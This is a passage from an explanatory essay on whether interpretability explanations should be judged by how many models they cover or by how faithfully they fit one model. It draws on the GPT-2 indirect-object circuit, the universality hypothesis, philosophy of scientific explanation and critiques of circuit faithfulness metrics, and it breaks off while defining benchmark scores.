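# Should interpretability be judged by how many models one explanation covers?

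## Features, circuits and the idea that networks learn the same things

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the network performs well. Because nobody picks those numbers by hand, the people who build a model generally cannot say how it reaches its answers, and researchers in this field try to recover the procedure afterwards. They aim for a mechanistic account, which explains a behaviour by naming the internal parts involved and describing what each part does and how the parts combine. Experimenters can test such an account by changing those parts.

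Much interpretability work describes one behaviour in one model. Progress could therefore be measured by counting how many distinct models and tasks a single explanation covers. Others would rather judge an explanation by how closely it fits the one model it describes, or by what it lets people do. The appeal of counting depends heavily on whether separately trained networks develop the same internal parts.

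### Inside a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model makes this prediction at the last token, "to", so it has to carry the name forward from a dozen tokens earlier.

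The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one running vector for each position in the text. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers pass information through it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

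Each layer consists of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of neurons that processes each position separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head divides its attention among that position and all the earlier ones, in shares that sum to one. It then averages the vectors at those positions, weighted by the shares, and adds a transformed copy of the result to the current position. The head therefore adds the vector Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ to position i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention from i to j, and W is a matrix learned in training and then fixed. Elhage and colleagues stress that A and W are separate. A determines where the information comes from, and W determines what the head copies and in what form. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

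A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The term owes much to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images. Its clearest example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. The essay describes features as directions because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the sentence about the store, a language model might represent "this name has appeared before" as a feature.

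A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a task. In *Zoom In*, the parts are features and the connections are the weights between them. Work on language models often uses coarser parts, such as whole attention heads, as does the field's standard example of a circuit.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In the sentence about the store, John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name. They generated sentences of this type from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56. A gap of that size makes "Mary"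 about 35 times as probable as "John".

A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out this procedure.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
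| Previous Token | the word after the first "John" | copies information about "John" one place forward |
| Induction | second "John" | uses that copied information to find the earlier "John", and so sends the same signal as the Duplicate Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | reads the signal at the second "John" and turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | final "to" | attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output |
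| Negative Name Mover | final "to" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | final "to" | copies the name to the output if the Name Movers are off |

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence, and then on a version with three unrelated names, which has no single plausible answer. They took one head's output from the second run, substituted it into the first along the head's direct route to the logits, and measured how far the gap between the two names' logits shrank. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Three of these attended mainly to the indirect object and nearly always copied other names when given them, so the researchers called them Name Movers. Another round of substitutions, to find what directed the Name Movers' attention, led to four S-Inhibition Heads, and a further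 round led to the heads that detect the repetition.

Tracing influence in this way suggests a circuit. Researchers test it by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network to see what changes. The crudest method sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This preserves the information that the head is outputting a name at that point but removes the information about which name.

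When they ablated all the attention outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its original gap between the names. That figure measures faithfulness, which is how well a circuit or an account matches what the model computes. Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing or replacing the rest of the model and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

Ablating all the Name Movers in the circuit reduced the gap by only 5%, far less than expected if these heads write the answer. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential of them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of the eight closely resemble ordinary Name Movers, while the rest behave in various ways (one seems to track the subjects of clauses). The researchers guess that dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, had pushed GPT-2 towards solutions that survive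 the loss of a part. Whatever the cause, a small drop after ablation does not show that a part was idle, and an experimenter who relied on that test alone would have ruled out the most important heads.

If the model finds its answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that each name comes up twice before the model has to answer. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

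Their account is also incomplete because it covers attention heads but not MLPs, although ablating every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. People still use the circuit as a point of comparison. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for instance, studies the same task in the same model three and a half years later.

### The universality hypothesis

All of this concerns one trained network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls such a network a model instance and defines it by its architecture, starting weights and training data. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and often the order of the training data, so two seeds give two instances of the same design. If someone retrained GPT-2 small from a new seed, would it develop Name Movers again?

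The heads would have no reason to reappear under the same numbers. One of the original three is head 9.9, meaning head 9 in layer 9, but as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Any claim that carries over has to be about what the heads do, how they connect, or roughly where in the network they sit. A larger model could differ in more than numbering. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these did not attend to either name.

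The hopeful view is that different networks learn the same things. Olah and colleagues make three claims in *Zoom In*. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that features connected by weights form circuits, which researchers can study and understand in the same way. The third, called the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

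They called all three claims speculative and their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, mainly curve detectors and detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in several image networks of different design, including some trained on a different set of photographs. They also described what better evidence would require. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures, so a correlation between two neurons in two networks does not show that they are the same feature. Researchers would have to identify several features in each of many models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

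The essay suggests that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in one model after another. If universality were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on the few models that matter most to society, and their findings would last only if developers stopped replacing those models so often. On this view, circuits research would continue in either case, but as a different kind of science. The essay also allows for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and researchers must learn others afresh for each one.

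The earliest evidence suggested that some features appear reliably across networks, while others appear in one network and have no counterpart in another. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost identical accuracy. They then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity on the same images was most similar. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. There were also signs that groups of units could match where single units did not. The researchers suggest, for example, that one network might use six units to represent human faces while another uses five.

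*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), a study of small networks that learn mathematical group operations, calls the two possibilities strong and weak universality. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, common principles underlie the models' solutions, but the features and circuits that implement them in any one model are somewhat arbitrary.

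For the sentence about the store, strong universality predicts that every retrained GPT-2 small contains the same classes of head, connected in the same way. Weak universality allows considerable variety. For example, every copy might suppress the repeated name, but one might detect the repetition with Duplicate Token Heads and another with Induction Heads alone. The explanation "find the repeated name and suppress it" would then cover both copies, while a list of head classes and their connections would cover only one.

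### Counting models and tasks

Breadth here means the number of distinct models and tasks on which one account passes a stated test, such as a minimum level of faithfulness or a successful prediction about what an ablation will do. Judged by the 2022 paper alone, the indirect-object account covers one task in one model, and its coverage of a second model, GPT-2 medium, is doubtful. Wang and colleagues did not regard this as a failing. They compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where close attention to one species yields discoveries about many others. Biologists can generalize from fruit flies because they know a lot about which of the flies' traits other animals share. Trott argues that research on language models lacks clear principles for choosing the reference class, the set of models to which a finding is meant to apply.

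Models in commercial use change within months. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, Claude Opus 4.1 retired on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its identifier. Five later Opus models are active, with earliest possible retirement dates from February to September 2027. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and the GPT-5.1 models followed on March 11, though the company kept both available to software developers. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, but it says one downside of retirement is that researchers lose access to the models for ongoing and comparative studies.

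A hand-built explanation of one such model could outlast the model's use, and its value would then depend on how much of it holds for the successor. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small, convenient networks will carry over to the large ones that people use. If it fails, they think the field should focus on automated methods that can interpret each important model directly.

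## The case for judging an explanation by how many models it covers

Suppose someone retrained GPT-2 small from a new seed and found no Name Movers. Wang and colleagues' account would still be true of the network they studied, but anyone who had read it as an account of how language models keep track of names would have to reconsider.

The case for breadth rests on four premises. The goal of a science is to find general claims. A mechanism found in one network may be an accident of one training run. With a general explanation, researchers can predict something about models nobody has studied. They also don't have to start again with each new release.

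### Samples of one

Trott defends the first premise with an old distinction between nomothetic research, which seeks general laws, and idiographic research, which describes individual cases. The standard examples are physics and history, respectively. A researcher who only wants to know about GPT-2 small can stop after describing its circuit. Trott thinks interpretability is "arguably" nomothetic, because finding universal circuits has been one of its aims from early on. Researchers study particular networks because they cannot study all of them, much as psychologists test a few hundred people to learn about human memory.

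A network under study is then a sample from a population that has to be defined. Changing a model's architecture, starting weights or training data gives another member of the population, and each can influence which mechanisms form. Trott notes that the definition could also include other conditions, such as the particular prompts, which would make the population even harder to define. Cognitive science has sampling problems too, since English speakers from Western, industrialized countries have long been overrepresented among its subjects. But people know roughly what a representative sample of humans would look like, and nobody can yet describe one for language models. The available models mostly exist because some company or research group had a use for them.

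Trott illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary paper on Pythia-14m, the smallest of a family of open models made for research. The paper reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 attach adjectives to their nouns. Because heads are numbered arbitrarily, a reviewer can fairly ask what general claim remains without the numbers, and the paper doesn't give one.

Studying only one network risks wasting effort on accidents, and it also limits how well anyone can explain that network. Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout caused GPT-2 small to develop Backup Name Movers. The obvious way to check is to train a second model of the same design without dropout and see whether the backups still form. Someone who studies only GPT-2 small can describe the backups in great detail and still not know why they are there.

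Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that heads or features that look like natural units in one network may turn out to be details of how that network happens to implement something more stable. They recommend varying the seed and other conditions, then revising the account to describe whatever stays the same. On this view, comparing models helps to find an explanation at the right level of description, as well as to check how far it reaches.

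### Unopened models and the cost of starting again

Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of most commercial models, so a general account is the only mechanistic account they can have of those models. Prediction is also a stricter test than fitting. Researchers who search a network for a circuit have many choices to make, and some set of heads will usually look good. They lose that freedom if they have to state in advance what they will find in a network they have never examined.

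However, past successes alone do not justify such a prediction. An explanation that holds in nine seeds of a small Pythia model may tell us almost nothing about a large commercial model with a different architecture and much more post-training. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to generality. Suppose that changing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. They hold that this result supports a claim about the conditions tested, but does not establish that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism or that the same change would work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

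They want researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, what interventions they mean, and which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. Others could then work out where the claim should transfer, a problem that causal inference researchers call transportability. An account checked on one model, with its conditions stated, might therefore be a better guide to the next model than an account checked on twenty without them, because stated conditions, unlike a count of models, give a reason to expect the same result again.

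One premise of the case is that an explanation covering many models would save researchers work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that each case now needs its own interpretation and that transfer between models and architectures could greatly speed up the work. How much it would save depends on which form of universality holds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, detailed findings and the methods behind them may transfer easily if strong universality is true. If only weak universality is true, they may stay tied to a model family or a task, and even a complete understanding of one model may not generalize. The premise therefore gives researchers a reason to look for transfer, but it isn't evidence that they will find it.

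### Trott's objections and replies

The argument that general explanations save work also has an obvious weakness. If software could automatically find the relevant circuit in any new model, nobody would need to know whether it matched the circuit found in an earlier one. Trott gives two replies. The first is that a theory of generalizability is a "progress marker" in itself, whatever work it saves, because it defines what makes two model instances alike or different. The second is that full automation would produce a vast number of findings about individual models, and researchers would need a shared vocabulary to describe how those findings agree and differ.

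Both replies are reasonable, but they concede the point about cost. They also defend a theory of what makes models alike, rather than breadth. Such a theory gains as much from correctly predicting that two models will differ as from correctly predicting that they will match, whereas a count of models covered goes up only for matches. Trott's proposed marker of progress is a typology, or "phylogeny", that predicts which pairs of models will share which mechanisms. Someone could do very well by that standard with accounts that each cover only a few models.

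Another reply, which Trott does not make, is that automated tools leave open how widely an explanation applies. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits found on one variant of a task against another variant of the same task. Both circuits stayed faithful when swapped in only 43 of 136 pairs. Running the tool again on each model does not remove that problem. People also trust a tool because it has worked on other models, so they are already relying on a general claim. This reply could weaken, since explaining a single model is getting easier and researchers are now asking whether AI agents can explain circuits in addition to finding them, as in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

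Another objection is that interpretability is idiographic, meaning that it aims to explain individual models. Trott grants that generalization would not matter in that case, but answers that researchers want universal circuits, which would make the field far more tractable. This answer covers only what researchers want. A company that needs to check one model before releasing it is sensibly trying to explain just that model.

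Trott also expects the objection that most developers publish neither extra seeds nor checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from partway through training. He thinks the problem is worse than that, because the models that exist are not a representative sample of the models that could exist. He replies that a question can matter even if it is hard to investigate, and he points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as open models that researchers can use now. This is a fair defence of the question, but a count of how many available models an explanation covers still partly measures what developers chose to release.

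The remaining objections concern his own proposals. The first is that two circuits are the same if they perform the same function. He replies that function is probably the only strictly necessary condition, but that other similarities, such as forming at the same point in training, add confidence. The second is that his experiment covers only very simple attention heads in one family of models. He replies that if generalization is a realistic goal at all, it ought to succeed there. Failure in such an easy case would have weakened the case for breadth, but success doesn't show that explanations will generalize in harder cases.

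### Explanation as unification

Philosophers of science have a different reason for valuing breadth, based on what understanding is. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asks why the kinetic theory of gases helps us understand gases. The theory treats a gas as molecules obeying the laws of mechanics, and from it physicists can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If that were all, Friedman thinks, they would only have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same laws of mechanics also yield Graham's law of diffusion, the heat capacities of gases, the orbits of the planets and the motion of falling bodies. Physicists can therefore accept the laws of mechanics and derive from them many facts they once had to accept separately.

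Friedman argues that the essence of scientific explanation is reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as given. If ten retrained copies of GPT-2 small each had an unrelated circuit for the sentence about the store, researchers would have ten separate facts to accept, however faithful each circuit was. If one procedure accounted for all ten copies, researchers would have only one fact to accept.

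Explanations are hard to count, as Friedman saw, because somebody could join the ten separate accounts with "and" and present the result as a single account of ten models. He answers that a statement counts as several if it splits into parts that people could accept on separate grounds. The joined account splits this way, since each part rests on ablations in its own network. Friedman admits that he has nothing very illuminating to add about what makes grounds separate. Anyone who scores interpretability by breadth faces the same problem and needs some rule against counting joined accounts as one.

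*Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (Kitcher, 1989) takes up Friedman's idea but counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (Roland, 2008) gives one of Kitcher's examples, in which two groups of organisms share a trait because they descend from a common ancestor that had it, the trait is heritable, and nothing intervened to change it. Biologists can fill in the blanks for many traits and species.

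In Kitcher's scheme, unifying power increases with the number of conclusions a set of patterns yields, decreases with the number of patterns, and increases with their stringency, meaning how hard their blanks are to fill. Stringency matters a good deal for interpretability. "The network transforms its input until the answer comes out" covers every model ever trained, but it is worthless because no model could fail to fit it. A pattern that requires one group of heads to detect the repeated name and another to turn attention away from it could easily fail, so each model that fits is evidence for the pattern.

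Kitcher also argues that a single case cannot reveal its own explanation. Noble gases such as neon hardly ever form compounds. Suppose a sample of neon sits beside another substance without reacting, and we know the complete causal history of every molecule. That history includes the fact that neon's outer electron shell is full, along with many others. For Kitcher, the general theory of how elements do and do not combine explains why the full shell is the crucial fact. Researchers who trace every influence inside one network are in a similar position, because a complete record of causes does not show which ones are important.

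This is the most ambitious argument for breadth, because it implies that nobody can fully assess the indirect-object circuit in isolation. But many philosophers side with Wesley Salmon, who held that explaining something means identifying its causes, and *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for Explanation* rejects the rival view in its title. Mechanistic interpretability looks more like Salmon's kind of explanation than Kitcher's. Experimenters can learn something about which causes matter from a single network, by changing them one at a time.

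Another danger is finding unity where none exists, which Roland shows Kitcher's criteria do not rule out. One can put "God willed that" in front of every premise in any set of patterns, then add the premise that whatever God wills happens. The new patterns yield the same conclusions, are equal in number and are just as hard to fill. They arguably unify better, since they all now share a form. One could pad an account of a circuit in the same way, by prefacing each step with "training favoured weights such that". The padded account would make the same predictions about ablations as the original, so it would pass the same tests in the same models, and counting models would not distinguish the two.

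### Measuring unification in bits

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, bring these ideas to interpretability. They collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from several schools of philosophy, and define many of them mathematically. Their formula for unification is

Unif(E) = 𝔼 log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

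Here E is the explanation and the x's are observations. The numerator is the probability of all the observations together if E is true, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the observations were independent. 𝔼 is the average over the observations one would expect if E were true. An explanation scores well if, assuming it is true, each observation carries information about the others.

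The formula applies to observations of any sort, so each observation can be the mechanism that researchers find in one network. Suppose two networks each detect the repeated name with either Duplicate Token Heads or Induction Heads alone. One researcher claims that the networks always share a mechanism and that the two mechanisms are equally likely. Under that claim, the probability that both networks use Duplicate Token Heads is 0.5, and so is the probability that any one network does. The score is log(0.5/(0.5 × 0.5)), which is one bit in base 2. The score is the same if both use Induction Heads, so the average is also one bit. A colleague claims that the mechanisms are independent. Every combination then has probability 0.25, and the score is log(0.25/0.25), or zero.

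The score rises to nine bits with ten networks that all share a mechanism, but it does not simply count models. A third researcher claims that every network uses Duplicate Token Heads. All the probabilities are now 1, so the score is log 1, which is zero. This is the most sweeping claim of the three, but it scores nothing for unification because it leaves no uncertainty about one network that observing another could reduce. It gets credit for precision and power instead, as the figures for two networks show. Precision is the expected log probability of both observations together, power is the sum of the expected log probabilities of each observation separately, and unification is precision minus power.

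| Claim | Precision (bits) | Power (bits) | Unification (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two networks always share one of two equally likely mechanisms | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Each network has either mechanism, independently | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both networks use Duplicate Token Heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these figures depends on what the networks contain. If researchers opened the two networks and found different mechanisms, the claim that they always match would be false, but it would still score one bit for unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat fit to the data as a separate virtue, accuracy, on which the false claim would score zero.

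They are pluralists who count unification as one of many virtues. In their view, a valid mechanistic explanation must first describe the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. They then rate valid explanations mainly on simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when devising the explanation) and being hard to vary, meaning that small changes would spoil the explanation. Fruitfulness is closest to the premise about unexamined models, since a network that nobody has examined is new data.

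They think the field neglects breadth. They rate circuit research well on accuracy but poorly on unification, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and have few general principles about which circuits will form. They suggest that cataloguing all the features in one model may be like naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. They also want unification within a model, where the same parts help explain several tasks, and give induction heads as an example.

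Ayonrinde and Jaburi's best argument against relying on fit alone is an extreme case. One can always explain a network's output by writing down every calculation that led to it. This record is perfectly accurate and traces every cause, but it treats each input separately and compresses nothing. They accept it as a valid explanation but not a good one. However, they object mainly to its complexity, and an explanation can be simple even if it covers only one model.

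### Breadth among other virtues

None of these writers proposes breadth as the only measure. Kitcher comes closest, holding that science makes explanatory progress as its unifying power increases. But even he, according to Roland, treats this as one of two basic ways science progresses, and his measure also includes stringency. Hu and colleagues make the search for what stays constant one of five principles; others concern whether a network uses the information it represents and what each part does. Advocates of breadth hold that it should count for a lot among explanations that have already passed a serious test in each model.

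Breadth and fit can conflict. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists both among five marks of a good theory, calling them scope and accuracy, alongside consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. A theory has scope when its consequences extend far beyond what its inventor set out to explain. Kuhn calls accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five but says it is rarely enough alone. For example, Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died, and Kepler would not have revised it if he had not already preferred it for other reasons.

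Kuhn argues that the marks of a good theory can conflict and that reasonable scientists weigh them differently. Kitcher likewise allows that there may be no definite answer about how to weigh more conclusions against fewer or stricter patterns. Suppose one account recovers 95% of a behaviour in a single model, and a looser one recovers 70% in each of twenty. Neither philosopher gives a rule for choosing between them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the choice depends on the researcher's goals.

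## The case for judging an explanation by its fit to one model

Anyone responsible for a single model would choose the account that recovers 95% of its behaviour. A hospital that summarizes patients' notes with a language model uses one trained network, and when that network makes a mistake, people want to know what went wrong inside it. An auditor also signs off one particular model. If an account is true of nineteen models out of twenty, the auditor still has to test it on this model, which could be the twentieth. The account's success on the other nineteen is only a reason to test it first.

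Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a technical reason for concentrating on specific models. Two networks with similar training and performance may have learned significantly different weights. Reasoning only from the architecture or training procedure therefore leaves out too much, so they propose verifying a model by working out the algorithm in its own weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that fit is a well-defined property. They argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that a researcher's explanation can be faithful to these.

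Some prominent work on large models takes this approach. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was already selling. Such an examination would be more useful before a release, when a company can still retrain or withhold the model.

### Calculating faithfulness

Researchers usually score a circuit's fit like this:

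faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance on the task, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. m(N) is its value for the full network, m(C) is its value when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and m(∅) is its value when they ablate everything. A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the full network and 0 if it performs the same as the fully ablated one.

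In GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two names was 3.56, and Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of it, or about 3.10. They divided one gap by the other without subtracting a baseline, which amounts to assuming that m(∅), the gap with everything ablated, is zero. Suppose the ablation instead substituted activations from the same sentence with the two names swapped. Ablating everything would then produce a gap of about the same size in favor of the wrong name, so m(∅) would be about −3.56. A circuit with a gap of 3.10 would score (3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56), or about 0.94, and a circuit with no gap would score 0.5 instead of 0.

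Scores can also go above 1 or below 0. Negative Name Movers make the right name less likely, so a circuit that omits them might have a larger gap than the full model. With a baseline of zero, a gap of 4.5 would score 1.26.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone running such a test has to make, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every token. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made all the same choices.

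They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its score substantially. Ablating at every token lowered it. Substituting activations from another sentence instead of averages also lowered it, although the difference was not statistically significant when connections were ablated. Depending on the method, the circuit that originally scored 87% could score above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections at specific tokens, the test closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

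Even the order in which researchers average and calculate percentages affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The average gaps are equal, so the circuit scores 100% if researchers average first, as Wang and colleagues did. If they calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, the score is (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. The circuit misrepresents the model on both sentences, but this is not visible in the 100% score. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real circuit. It matched the model reasonably well on average, but its scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

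Miller and colleagues think there often isn't one correct ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. Ablating with Wang and colleagues' averages preserves the information that a name should come next, but ablating with zeros removes it. Researchers should therefore use zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages if they only want to know how it chooses between names.

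Miller and colleagues confirmed the point in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they already knew, because a compiler had written it into the weights. It calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. This connection is necessary if researchers ablate by replacing activations with zeros, but not if they substitute activations from other inputs. Three automatic search methods had appeared to get the circuit wrong, but all three recovered it perfectly when compared with the correct circuit for the type of ablation they used.

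This defends faithfulness scores reasonably well, as long as researchers say exactly which ablation they used, but it makes scores hard to compare. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit research, changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, and each research group's code tends to have one ablation built in.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score can be the worse one. They compared pairs of equally large circuits on faithfulness, measured by how closely their output probabilities matched the model's, and on how often they gave the model's own answer to new prompts (or, for one task, a correct answer). In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new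 prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute this to ablation, which replaces everything outside a circuit and so changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit may therefore score well because it happens to work with the replacements. When they restored some of the model's original signals, the ranking became correct in 96 of 100 persistent cases they had selected.

However, their test on new prompts also replaces activations in the rest of the model when running each circuit, so they are comparing one measure of fit with another, not with the true mechanism. The errors can also be small. In a separate experiment with hand-edited versions of the indirect-object circuit, the wrongly preferred circuit agreed with the model 2.75 percentage points less often on average than the alternative when both measures replaced activations with those from other prompts. The average gap was 15 points when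 the faithfulness score replaced them with zeros.

### Right outputs from the wrong steps

An explanation could match all of a model's outputs and still be wrong about the steps that produce them. For example, many sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list using different steps.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of the problem. Researchers often try to make a layer easier to understand by replacing it with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. They then study the transcoder and assume that what they learn is also true of the layer.

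The layer in Olah's example returns the absolute value of every number in a list. It uses two neurons for each number x to compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Transcoders trained on random lists learned features that almost exactly matched these neurons. Olah then replaced about 5% of the training inputs with the same list, which had 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that responds to this list and produces all three 1s at once. Training penalizes a transcoder for having many features active, so using one feature instead of three reduces the penalty. The output is right, but anyone studying the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorized the list.

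A different test, slightly raising the first number in the repeated list, would expose the mistake. Only the layer's first output would rise, but in the transcoder the memorizing feature would become more active and raise all three outputs. To fix this, Olah trained the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the layer does. The memorizing feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted.

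Olah calls these results very preliminary, but other researchers have found related problems. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* is about transcoders that can write to several later layers, the kind Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude. In a toy model with a known algorithm, such transcoders can represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. For example, an inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin might appear as a direct link from Dallas to Austin. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents evidence of a similar failure in models trained with mostly zero weights to make them easier to interpret.

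These failures are a problem for anyone who equates fit with matching outputs, but they are just as much a problem for judging an explanation by how many models it covers, because an explanation with the wrong steps could match the outputs of twenty models. Olah also ranks faithfulness above simplicity. He thinks that if transcoders fail to find the simplest description, models become harder to understand, but if transcoders find the wrong mechanism, researchers can no longer rely on them to learn true things.

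### A shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports the results of a competition based on it. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include the indirect-object task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard sets of grade-school science questions. The organizers pair a model with a task only if the model is right at least 75% of the time.

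One track of the benchmark is about finding circuits. Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and the organizers calculate the faithfulness f of each on hidden prompts. They summarize the nine scores with two measures, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

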